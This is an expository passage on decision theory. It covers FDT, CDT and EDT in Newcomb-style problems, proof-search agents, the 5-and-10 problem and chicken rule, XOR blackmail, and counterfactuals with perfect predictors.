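| Expected payoff of two-boxing | $991,000 | $11,000 |

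The methods disagree only about the probability of a full box given two-boxing, and the rest of the table follows from that probability. However sure an FDT agent is that the box is full, when it supposes that it two-boxes, it also supposes that the predictor foresaw this. So, contrary to a common objection, being nearly certain of a full box gives the agent no reason to change its mind and take the extra $1,000.

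Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT relies on "impossible interventions". They argue that changing the act while holding the prediction fixed is like imagining that a well-functioning calculator displays 3159 when 6288 + 1048 is still 7336. But a world where a calculator malfunctions contains no contradiction. Only the stipulations that the calculator works and that the predictor never errs rule out such worlds. FDT's own intervention changes the sum itself, which is impossible in a stricter sense, so if CDT's intervention is wrong, the reason must be that it leads to bad advice.

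Levinstein and Soares present a case of bad advice in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, adapting an example from Arif Ahmed. Death, a perfect predictor, tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. Yesterday he predicted whether you would be in Damascus or Aleppo, and he will go where he predicted. You survive if you are in the other city, and survival is worth $1,000 to you. For $1 you can buy a truly random coin, which Death can't predict. Using it to choose your city gives you an even chance of survival. Without it you will certainly die.

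A CDT agent doesn't buy the coin. It holds Death's location fixed, so if it thinks the two cities equally likely, it values staying in Damascus at $500 and the coin at $499. If it thinks one city likelier, going to the other looks better still. An FDT agent supposes that its function outputs "stay", which puts Death in Damascus, and then that it outputs "flee", which puts Death in Aleppo, so it values both options at nothing and the coin at $499. Two-boxers have a harder time defending CDT here than in Newcomb's problem, because the agent itself expects to die if it follows CDT's advice. But an EDT agent also buys the coin, so the case favours FDT over CDT without showing that anyone needs impossible suppositions.

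FDT's advice differs from EDT's because of where the arrows go in FDT's graph. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. With the variables renamed, an EDT agent can use the same probabilities as in Newcomb's problem, and a CDT agent can use the same graph. The EDT agent therefore neither smokes nor two-boxes, while the CDT agent does both. An FDT agent needs a different graph for the smoking lesion problem, with an arrow from F to the act but none from F to the cancer, because a lesion does not compute anyone's decision function. It therefore smokes, although it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also describes a predictor who is accurate only because she looks at eye colour and 99% of blue-eyed people two-box. A blue-eyed FDT agent two-boxes in this case because its graph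 has no arrow from F to her prediction.

### Which other facts change

In these examples, a person who understands the story draws the arrows, and FDT has no rule for drawing them. Yudkowsky and Soares first consider a more general operation that takes any statement of logic or mathematics and returns the agent's probabilities supposing that it is true. One could use it to ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define this operation, so they give the agent the graph as an input, along with its beliefs. Pearl explains how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a similar account for subjunctive dependence. They add that such an account may not even be possible within Pearl's framework, and that the lack of one is perhaps the largest open problem for their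 theory.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, split the problem in two. Drawing the graph requires finding every place in the world where something runs the agent's algorithm. A detailed description of the world lists transistors or particles without marking which of them carry out which algorithm. A copy may be in another programming language, or somebody may have deliberately scrambled its code. Partial copies are even harder to find. If an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the graph should show the opponent's move depending on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. A search for exact copies would not reveal that dependence.

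Even when every copy of the agent's algorithm is marked, it isn't clear how far a change in its output should spread. Some programs never mention the algorithm but give outputs that correlate with its output, and some agents act on a rough model of what it will do. Levinstein and Soares say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms as well as one of logical counterfactuals, and that neither theory is complete. The 99% predictor requires the theory of similarity, because subjunctive dependence is defined as holding between systems that compute the same function, and a predictor who is sometimes wrong has computed a slightly different one.

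The intervention itself never produces a contradiction, and the graph shows why. F has no arrows leading into it. In reality, A's code settles what A returns, but the graph leaves the code out, so nothing in it conflicts with setting F to "two". A more detailed graph would lose this advantage. A's run consists of many small steps, each of them a fact of arithmetic, and if the graph had a node for every step, we would have to decide which step comes out differently and whether the predictor's simulation goes wrong at the same place. (Philosophers have disputed since 2018 whether "my decision algorithm" has to name one fixed function at all.)

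### Searching for proofs

The environment E is a program whose code already determines what depends on A's output, so *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) uses no graph. Its agent has the source code of both programs and searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if A returns a, then E returns u". It then returns the a paired with the largest u it found. *Controlling Constant Programs*, which credits this model to Vladimir Slepnev, points out that the task is odd because the agent is trying to control E's output, which is already determined since E has no inputs.

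In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, short proofs show that E returns 1,000,000 if A returns "one" and 1,000 if A returns "two". Both statements follow from the text of E, whatever code A has. The agent finds both proofs and returns "one".

But because A will not return "two", the statement "if A returns 'two', E returns 5" is also true in classical logic. The agent will not find a proof of this statement if its limit on proof length is high enough. Suppose it found such a proof and still returned "one". It would also have a proof that two-boxing pays 1,000. Together, the two proofs imply that A does not return "two", and a few more steps would prove that two-boxing pays two million. With room for those steps, the agent would find that proof too and return "two", which contradicts the supposition. So it proves no false payoff for the option it does not take. Anything it proves about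 the option it does take is true if its axioms are true.

An example in the comments under the post shows that true statements alone would not be enough. Suppose E gives 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, but the agent relies on a source that tells it that it will get 1 if it takes action 1 and 5 if it takes action 2. It takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent never took action 1.

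Soares and Fallenstein give a version that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome it checks the actions and returns the first one that can be proved in Peano arithmetic (PA, the standard axioms for the whole numbers) to lead to that outcome. They test it on a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs, where exploiting the other player scores 3, mutual cooperation 2, mutual defection 1, and being exploited 0. There is no proof that either move yields 3, since both programs make the same move. There is a proof that cooperating yields 2, so the program cooperates. Nobody has to mark the copies of the agent in advance, because a proof about E has to cover them, however well hidden they are.

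A program cannot in general tell whether a proof of a statement exists, so Soares and Fallenstein give theirs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers such questions. They defend this by saying that they are defining the best action, not writing practical software. The method also needs proofs of definite outcomes, which are often unavailable when chance plays a part.

It also involves a substantive choice about which facts to hold fixed, as a game of Slepnev's shows. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein describe, a human and a proof-searching agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each receives that many dollars if the numbers sum to at most 10, and nothing otherwise. The human reasons that the agent will foresee whatever he writes and adapt, so he writes 9. The agent simulates him, proves that he writes 9, and writes 1. The human chose 9 only because he expected the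 agent to adapt, but the agent treats the 9 as fixed because it can compute his number outright. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor gets less money.

### The 5-and-10 problem

Slepnev's first agent is safe because it collects every proof up to the limit before it acts. E does not determine what that limit should be, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) calls it a magic constant. An agent with no limit has to act on some proof without waiting for all the others, so it can go wrong on a problem as simple as choosing between $5 and $10.

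Suppose an agent will take the $10 unless it can prove that taking the $5 would pay more. The following program checks for one proof of that kind:

```
def E():
    if A() == 10:
        return 10
    else:
        return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 5 then E() = 5,
                  and if A() = 10 then E() = 0":
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

PA proves the statement in quotation marks, which we can call S, and the agent takes the $5. S looks absurd because E pays 10 to an agent that takes the $10. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem is that, for any statement X, if PA proves "if PA proves X, then X", then PA proves X. So PA proves "if PA proves X, then X" only when it can prove X anyway, though one might expect it to do so for every X, as a modest claim that its own proofs are reliable.

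To see why, let L be the sentence "if PA proves L, then S". (Gödel's method lets us build such self-referential sentences in arithmetic.) Suppose PA proves L. Then PA also proves that it proves L, and from these two it proves S. We are assuming that if PA proves S, then S is true. So if PA proves L, then S is true, which is what L states. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves L. It therefore proves that it proves L, and so proves S.

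For the agent choosing between $5 and $10, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. Then the agent's search succeeds, and it returns 5.
3. E therefore returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of S has a false "if" part and is true as well.
5. So if PA proves S, then S is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the text of the two programs, so PA proves this conditional.
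6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

There is no mistake in the proof, and S is true in the classical sense. The agent never takes the $10, so "if A() = 10 then E() = 0" is true for the same reason that it's true that the unheated butter would not have melted. Decision theorists call such a statement a spurious counterfactual. Here the agent makes it true by acting on it. (The argument assumes an oracle or an unlimited search. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result when the limit is high enough.)

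Slepnev's first agent would still take the $10, because it would find both S and the obvious proof that taking the $10 pays $10, and together they would lead it to that choice. An agent that acts on the first payoffs it proves may act before it finds the obvious proof, so its choice depends on the order of its search, which is unrelated to the amounts of money.

### The chicken rule

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* deals with this by adding a step at the start. If the agent can prove that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. The post calls this playing chicken with the universe, and a comment gives an earlier wording, "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". If no such proof exists, the agent finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff.

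With this rule, the agent cannot prove that taking the $10 pays nothing, as long as PA proves only truths. Suppose it could. It can also prove, from the text of E, that taking the $10 pays $10. Together these imply that the agent does not take the $10, so PA proves that too. But then the rule makes the agent take the $10, and PA has proved something false. The Löbian argument now fails at step 2, because if PA proved S, it would also prove that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent would then take it.

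The post gives the same argument for Newcomb's problem. PA proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If PA proved any other payoff for either option, it would also prove that the agent doesn't choose that option, and the agent would then choose it, contradicting the proof. So PA proves only these payoffs, and the agent one-boxes.

A drawback of the rule is that the agent cannot prove what it will choose. We can prove that it one-boxes if we assume that PA proves only truths, but PA itself cannot. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities, and an agent able to rewrite its own code might remove the rule. Chris Leong's erasure, proposed in 2019, avoids the 5-and-10 problem differently. It first removes the information that fixes the agent's choice, then considers the alternatives.

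The rule also gives something like a consistent world for each option. PA can't prove that the agent doesn't two-box, so adding "A returns 'two'" to PA's axioms doesn't create a contradiction. In the resulting theory, the box is empty and the payoff is $1,000. A commenter on the post welcomed this as a way to construct counterfactual worlds "in form of consistent formal theories".

Every consistent theory of this kind has a model, a mathematical structure in which all its statements are true. In a model where this agent two-boxes, it does so only because of the chicken rule, so the model must contain a "proof" that the agent does not two-box. No real proof of that exists. The "proof" is instead an object that counts as a whole number in the model but is larger than every ordinary whole number. Such a world is consistent, but it is hardly what people have in mind when they wonder what two-boxing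 would have paid.

The commenter's enthusiasm soon faded for another reason. One could get much the same theories by replacing every occurrence of A in E with an equivalent program too complicated for PA to analyse. But finding every occurrence of A is the hard part of the problem, and the graph method leaves that part open.

### Can the length of a proof tell us?

Spurious counterfactuals often have more roundabout proofs than genuine ones. Commenters on the 2011 post suggested using this difference as a test, an idea others had already raised on a private discussion list. One reply objected that adjusting the formal system to lengthen certain proofs could make the test give any answer. Scott Garrabrant later made a similar informal conjecture. Roughly, if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not-ψ", or if only the first has a proof, then ψ would really happen if φ were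 true.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes this with two short programs. (The environment, E below, is U in the original.)

```
def A():
    found = (PA proves "if A() = 1 then E() = 10")
    return 1 if found else 2

def E():
    if A() == 2:
        return 5
    return 10 if (PA is consistent) else 0
```

Action 2 certainly yields 5, so the agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that action 1 yields 10. PA is consistent, as nearly every mathematician believes, so it seems clear that action 1 would yield 10, but PA proves that it would yield 0.

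The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and E does not return 0. Then PA is consistent, since otherwise E would return 0. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, E returns 10. PA also proves that the search succeeds, and therefore that the agent takes action 1. So PA proves that E returns 10, and that this happens only if PA is consistent. PA therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem means that PA is inconsistent, a contradiction. Hence if the agent takes action 1, E returns 0.

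PA does not prove the opposite conditional, that if the agent takes action 1, it gets something other than 0. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out that it is inconsistent. If it were, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. Since only one of the two conditionals is provable, the conjecture implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and arithmetic would be inconsistent. In fact the search fails, and the agent takes action 2 for a payoff of 5.

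If the agent's search is limited to proofs of length n, PA can prove both that action 1 yields 10 and that it yields 0. The first can be proved by running the agent and observing that it takes action 2. This proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The wrong conditional, that action 1 yields 0, has a shorter proof, whose length grows only with the logarithm of n.

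One might doubt the intuition that this counterfactual is wrong, because an agent that takes action 1 for no provable reason is peculiar. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* defends the intuition by pointing to the step from "the agent takes action 1" to "its search must have succeeded", which reasons from an effect back to its cause. An intervention on a causal graph blocks that kind of inference by cutting the arrows into the node, but logic has no accepted counterpart to cutting an arrow. The defence should persuade anyone who already thinks that decisions call for interventions. A defender of backtracking would find it less convincing, but would still have to explain why one agent's choice should cast doubt on arithmetic.

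The chicken rule applies only when PA proves that the agent will not take some action. In the 5-and-10 problem, PA proves that the agent will not take the $10, and the spurious payoff follows from that. In the counterexample, PA never proves that the agent will not take action 1, so the rule does not detect the fault.

A puzzle called Troll Bridge has the same structure. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses as a result of inconsistent reasoning. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". Suppose the agent can prove C. It would then cross only if it could also prove that crossing is worthwhile. Its reasoning would then be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, C is provable. The agent therefore refuses to cross because it has proved that crossing would show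 it to be unsound, even though a sound reasoner could have crossed safely.

### A contradiction the agent must not reach

Both methods have the agent reason from a contradiction, and both depend on the agent never deriving all the consequences. The graph prevents the agent from doing so by omitting the code that determines F. In proof search, the agent can see all the code, but a limit on what it can prove stops it from deriving them all.

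*What a reduction of “could” could look like* explains how that limit works. After the agent finds that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, it can't go on to prove that it will return "one", even though it knows its own program. If it could, it could also prove that it does not return "two", and from that prove anything at all about two-boxing. But to prove that it will return "one", it would have to know that its search won't turn up a proof of some larger payoff for two-boxing. That is true only if its axioms are consistent, which by Gödel's theorem it can't prove. The chicken rule makes this inability to predict its own output a deliberate part of the agent's design.

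*Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (Abram Demski, posting as abramdemski, 2015) proposes an agent that checks whether sets of statements are consistent but deliberately plans as though the results were random. For example, it might give any set a one-half chance of eventually turning out inconsistent. Before learning any results, it chooses a policy for responding to them, counting impossible worlds as well as possible ones. Demski illustrates the benefit with bets on distant digits of pi. Someone who has lost such a bet can now prove that she could never have won it, and may see no reason to pay. If others can predict this, nobody will bet with her. An agent that keeps the impossible outcome in its calculations pays, and so gets offered favourable bets. Demski presents the argument as informal and admits that any probabilities chosen for the checks would be very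 rough.

These protections work when an agent reasons about itself but fail when it reasons about another program. Soares and Fallenstein apply their proof search to a program that always returns "Low", where "High" would pay 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. PA proves that the program doesn't return "Med", so it also proves that if the program returned "Med" it would get 3. If the search checks "Med" before "High", it reports "Med" as the program's best option. This cannot happen when the program is the proof search itself. If PA proved that the search would not return some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. The search would then return either that action, making PA wrong, or another action that actually leads to the best outcome.

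They ask which laws of logic fail when a deterministic algorithm gives an output other than its actual one, and how that failure affects other statements, but they are not sure these questions are meaningful. An agent that is still deliberating doesn't need the answers. But an onlooker who has traced A's run to the end can prove that A doesn't two-box. If she wants to know what two-boxing would have paid, she can prove any amount, because a false premise implies everything, and the graph gives her only the answer that somebody built into it.

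## Situations a two-boxing agent cannot be in, 2017–2021

Program A chose without seeing what the predictor had done. If agents can see the predictor's action before choosing, some of them can never reach the situation the problem describes. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem, which they credit to Gary Drescher (2006), in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees both boxes full and has to choose.

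CDT and EDT agents both take both boxes. The EDT agent one-boxed when the large box was opaque because doing so would have been good news about the contents, but now it can see them. An FDT agent still takes only the large box. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* describes two ways of reaching that answer. An agent using timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, accepts that the box is full but concludes that it would have been empty if its algorithm had output "take both". A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best beforehand, which includes one-boxing on seeing a full box.

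Parfit's Hitchhiker, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers it a lift if it will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine in town. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in town, CDT and EDT agents see nothing to gain by paying. They know this beforehand, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. If she is equally accurate with lies and honest promises, an agent that would pay has an expected loss of $10,990, and one that would not has an expected loss of $990,000.

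In both problems, someone provides a benefit worth $1 million if and only if she predicts that the agent will later give up $1,000. Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because cheating a rescuer feels wrong in a way that outwitting a predictor doesn't. They also point out that CDT and EDT agents would commit in advance to one-boxing if they could, and that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the large box. But they argue mainly from results, since agents that would one-box almost always find the large box full.

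If the predictor is perfect, no two-boxer ever sees a million dollars in the large box, because she would have foreseen that they would take both boxes and left it empty. Two-boxers argue that once the money is in plain view, leaving $1,000 behind achieves nothing, but this argument applies to a two-boxer who sees the million, and a few of those exist only if the predictor is fallible, for example right 99% of the time. With a perfect predictor, no world contains such a person, just as none contains a hitchhiker who has reached town and won't pay. Replacing the agent with a different program made two-boxing possible in the original problem, but it doesn't help here, because no two-boxing program can see the million either.

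### Which policies have a world

With transparent boxes, a policy specifies what the agent does if the large box is full and what it does if the box is empty, so there are four policies. For each policy, we can check whether a full box fits the predictor's rule and whether an empty box does. The answers depend on whether the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent *would* one-box on seeing it full, as in Drescher's version, or if and only if the agent *does* one-box.

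| If full, the agent takes | If empty, the agent takes | Consistent worlds when she fills the box for agents that *would* one-box on seeing it full | Consistent worlds when she fills the box for agents that *do* one-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | Full, $1,000,000 | Full, $1,000,000 |
| One | Two | Full, $1,000,000 | Full, $1,000,000; or empty, $1,000 |
| Two | One | Empty, $0 | None |
| Two | Two | Empty, $1,000 | Empty, $1,000 |

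Under the "would" rule, what the agent would do if it saw a full box determines what the predictor puts in the box, so every policy has exactly one consistent world. Under the "does" rule, the four policies have one, two, zero and one consistent worlds, respectively.

A policy of always doing the opposite of what the box reveals about the prediction has no consistent world under the "does" rule. If the box is full, the agent takes both, so the box should have been empty. If it is empty, the agent takes one, so it should have been full. No perfect predictor can follow the "does" rule with such an agent. A policy of always doing what was predicted has two consistent worlds under that rule. The agent could get $1,000,000 or $1,000, and the problem doesn't determine which. An agent that ranks policies by their payoffs can therefore rank only two of the four under the "does" rule, but can rank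 all four under the "would" rule.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* includes a version in which the predictor instead leaves the large box empty if and only if the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. The best policy is then to take one box if the large box is empty and both if it is full. An agent with this policy finds the large box full, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. Whether a two-boxer can see the million therefore depends on the exact wording of the predictor's rule.

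### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Nate Soares argues that the purpose of decisions is to rule out worlds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, published the piece, an exchange with an anonymous correspondent who had read *Cheating Death in Damascus*. On his view, a programmer writes a decision algorithm so that any output other than the best action would be contradictory. He compares this with tax software, whose code leaves only one consistent way for electricity to flow through the transistors, the way that completes the tax return.

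Soares's example is the cosmic-ray case, in which a ray might reverse an agent's choice between $1 and $100 and leave it needing an expensive check-up. Soares adds a sentence to the problem: the agent *knows* that it will take the $100 if and only if a ray strikes. As in the original case, an EDT agent takes the $1 to avoid evidence that it has been struck, so the added sentence is true and the problem is consistent. CDT and FDT agents see that taking the $100 doesn't attract cosmic rays, so they take it without being struck, which makes the added sentence false. The problem is therefore contradictory for CDT and FDT agents, and Soares counts this in their favour because nobody can put them in that situation.

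An agent can also rule out worlds it would have liked, however. A two-boxer with transparent boxes makes the world with the million inconsistent.

Soares's other example is XOR blackmail. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter demanding $1,000. It states that he has sent it if and only if exactly one of the following is true:

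- There are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

He then predicts what she would do and sends the letter only if its statement is true. Letter and termites can combine in four ways, but only two are consistent with each policy. The expected losses below use the 1% chance of termites from *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*.

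| Policy on receiving the letter | If there are termites | If there are no termites | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Both policies carry the same risk of termites, but an agent who would pay gets the letter 99 times in 100, compared with once in 100 for an agent who would refuse. CDT and FDT agents refuse, since paying has no effect on termites. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would be strong evidence that her house has no termites. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) presents this as a problem in which EDT fails, although it succeeds in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus.

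### The complaint that such problems contradict themselves

The correspondent suspected that many problems with perfect predictors are inconsistent, in which case it wouldn't matter what any theory recommends in them. If the agent has the letter and refuses to pay, she must have termites, and if she pays, she must not. So she seems able to change whether her house already has termites. The correspondent concluded that the best policy at the start is to refuse, but that for someone who has the letter, it is to pay.

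The correspondent had a similar worry about Death in Damascus. Game theorists usually assume that players have correct beliefs, including about their own choices, and choose the best response to them. A CDT agent in Damascus can't do both, because as soon as it correctly expects to be in one city, it prefers the other. Soares answers that this depends on which counterfactuals define the "best" response. Under FDT's counterfactuals, Death will find the agent in either city, so if the journey to Aleppo costs anything, the best response is to stay in Damascus, and the agent can correctly expect to do so.

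Soares denies that paying is ever the best response to the letter, since it amounts to burning $1,000. He grants that some branches of the problem are inconsistent, but thinks this is true of every decision problem. A deterministic agent will do only one thing, so a full enough description of it makes all its other options contradictory.

He also says the problem works with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and we can check this by keeping the 1% chance of termites. Given the letter, an agent who would refuse has an even chance of having termites, while one who would pay has a chance of about 1 in 10,000. All four combinations of letter and termites can occur under either policy, so no branch is contradictory. The EDT agent still pays and loses more on average, about $10,980 compared with $10,000 for an agent who refuses. The dispute over whether to pay therefore doesn't depend on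 a contradiction.

With a perfect predictor, it is still unclear what the agent should think as she holds the letter. Soares advises her to compare the two policies across all the worlds, as the table does, as if she were not yet sure whether her situation is contradictory, rather than treat the letter as information about which world she is in. He reasons that the predictor has to work out what she would do before he can decide whether to send the letter. The predictor does this by imagining her with the letter in a house without termites. If she would refuse there, the imagined situation contradicts itself, and he can send the letter only when there are termites. Soares says that forcing the contradiction "never works, but it always would've worked". His co-author Ben Levinstein likens this to a standard method in game theory, in which players reason about positions they would never reach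 if everyone played rationally.

The correspondent granted that FDT is best when judged in advance, but argued that someone who cares about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she has learned. Soares replied that he wants to be the kind of agent who sees two full boxes. This restates the disagreement about which standpoint to judge a choice from, which the contradictory worlds don't settle.

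*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* later gave a mathematical version of Soares's idea and showed a limit to it. The agent in this model doesn't know which policy the predictor has attributed to it and prepares for the worst case. If it acts against the attributed policy, that history ends, and the calculation excludes its probability, treating it as the probability of a contradiction. In the original Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes eliminates every history in which the predictor expected it to two-box, so it can count on the million. In XOR blackmail, the same reasoning favours refusing to pay.

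Learning from repeated play fails for transparent boxes under Drescher's rule. If the predictor expects the agent to two-box, she leaves the large box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it can't prove her wrong by one-boxing. It learns to expect an empty box regardless of what it would have done with a full one. If the predictor occasionally fills the box by mistake, the agent can one-box on a full box, and over enough rounds this becomes the best policy. In the policy table, by contrast, we assumed that the predictor is right about the whole policy, including the parts the agent never acts on.

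### Inputs in place of situations

To apply Drescher's rule to a two-boxer, the predictor has to know what the two-boxer would do on seeing a full box. But if the predictor is perfect, a two-boxer can never see a full box, so supposing that he does leads to a contradiction. By the principle of explosion, it then follows both that he takes one box and that he takes two. Chris Leong's *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018) addresses this problem for Parfit's Hitchhiker, where the driver has to work out what an agent that never pays would do in town.

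Leong considers giving the driver a tiny chance of error. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 10,000, and the driver picks up every hitchhiker if the number is 1 and otherwise never errs. If the number is 120, we can easily imagine that it was 1 instead, and then an agent that never pays could be in town without contradiction. But an agent might reasonably treat a perfect driver differently from a very good one, so we may not be able to infer how it would treat the perfect driver from how it treats the very good one.

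The driver could instead predict whether the agent could coherently be in town at all. Leong doesn't see what this would mean concretely. If the situation is impossible, it is hard to say what an agent commits to by resolving not to pay in it. Also, all impossible situations are logically equivalent.

His solution is for the driver to ask how the agent responds to an *input* that represents being in town. A program given the observations that a traveller in town would make has to respond in some way, even if only by doing nothing or crashing. This holds even if the program could never receive those observations in reality.

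Leong formalizes this, setting the fare at $50. He starts from "world models with holes", collections of facts about the world that leave out how the agent makes decisions. The Hitchhiker problem requires three, each paired with a sequence of observations.

| Model | Agent's observations | Prediction | Does the agent pay? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desert | Open | Not in town yet | None |
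| 2 | Desert, then town | Will pay | Open | $50 if it pays |
| 3 | Desert, then still desert | Won't pay | Not in town | $1,000,000 |

The observations also include the rules of the problem, as if an oracle had told them to the agent. The agent then acts in two steps:

1. A fact-derivation algorithm f turns the sequence of observations into the number of a model. For "desert, then town", it returns 2. This algorithm is the same whatever the agent's way of deciding.
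2. A decision algorithm d turns that number into an action.

If we fill the hole in model 2 with an agent that never pays, we get a contradiction, because in that model the driver correctly predicted payment. Using numbers avoids this, because the number 2 is only a label that any decision algorithm can accept as input. So for a sequence of observations o that only some agents could make, Leong defines what any other agent would do in that situation as d(f(o)).

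To make her prediction, the driver takes the sequence "desert, then town", which gives the number 2, and works out what the agent's decision algorithm returns for 2. If it returns "pay", she takes the agent to town. If it returns "don't pay", she leaves the agent in the desert, which results in model 3. In that case, the agent never receives the input 2 because of how its algorithm would respond to it. The policy table for transparent boxes depends on the same step, since we looked up what a two-boxer does with a full box even though he never sees one.

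In an update to the post, Leong concedes that UDT already does something very similar. A UDT agent chooses a policy that includes responses even to inputs that an agent following it could never receive. He says his main contribution is examining a part of UDT that people rarely discuss in detail. In *A Short Note on UDT*, he calls a situation "conditionally consistent" if some agents could be in it and others couldn't. He also notes that the method doesn't cover cases where the predictor admits only agents with particular source code, because an agent's responses to inputs don't explain why it is or isn't in the situation. Alignment Forum's *Perfect Predictor*, a reference entry that Leong created, repeats the solution and its connection to UDT.

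A commenter on *A Short Note on UDT* objected that Leong was throwing out useful understanding by treating an observation as just an index for looking up an action. For example, we may want to ask whether what happens in a situation matters morally, and we can't answer that from an index. The commenter preferred to treat impossible situations as "real enough" for an agent to find itself in them. On this view, we can place an agent in town even if it remembers that the driver expected it not to pay and didn't take it there. Leong answered that the index isn't arbitrary, because agents that can reach town take the same observations to mean that they are in town.

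That is enough for the driver, who only needs to know what the agent would do if she dropped it off. It is less useful for judging whether refusing to pay in town would be a mistake, because the method yields an action but no world in which that action has a payoff. The only payoff it gives for never paying is the $1,000,000 loss in the desert.

The method also does not help with program A in the original problem, because A receives an ordinary input there and only its returning "two" is impossible. Leong suggests extending the method to questions such as what would follow if the 1000th digit of pi were even, by giving the agent this claim as an observation. He admits that this offers few hints about how to solve such problems in general.

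Leong returned to the wording of the problem in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* (2019). He lists three assumptions that can't all be true of a two-boxer:

- She sees $1,000,000 in the box.
- The money is there only if the predictor expects her to one-box on seeing it.
- The predictor is perfect.

Read literally, the problem therefore allows only one-boxing, so there is nothing to decide. Leong thinks that people avoid this by quietly relaxing the first assumption, so that either the agent *or the predictor's simulation of it* sees the full box. He had earlier described this step as erasing what the agent saw. A commenter responded with a short Haskell program to show that two-boxing is a consistent outcome, and challenged him to say which part he disagreed with. Leong did not dispute the program itself, but said that someone has to justify treating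 it as the same problem, since the problem usually says that *you* see a full box. The commenter then agreed that Leong was only justifying what others already did.

### Must an oracle be right about bets that nobody makes?

A perfect predictor is never wrong about what agents actually do, but it is less clear whether she must also be right in the worlds an agent considers and then rejects. Leong addressed this question in *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* (2021), using a betting problem as described by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games and you must bet on one of the teams.

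| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| You bet on the Yankees | +1 | −2 |
| You bet on the Red Sox | −1 | +2 |

Before you bet, an infallible Oracle tells you whether you will win. If she says you will win, the Red Sox seem the better bet, because a winning bet pays 2 on them and 1 on the Yankees. If she says you will lose, the Red Sox again seem better, because you lose 1 on them instead of 2 on the Yankees. An EDT agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 0.7 per game, whereas someone who always bets on the Yankees gains an average of 0.7.

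Leong thinks the mistake is to assume that the prediction also holds in worlds that don't occur. Suppose the Yankees are going to win, and you will bet on them if the Oracle says you will win. She can then safely say so. She needn't consider what would happen if you heard this and bet on the Red Sox, because she would not have said it if you were going to do that.

There are some people to whom she can't truthfully announce either a win or a loss. Leong's example is someone who bets on the Red Sox when told that he will win and on the Yankees when told that he will lose. If the Yankees are going to win, both announcements would turn out false. He is like the agent in the policy table that does the opposite of what the box reveals. When the Yankees are going to win, the four betting policies have one, two, zero and one consistent worlds, just as under the "does" rule.

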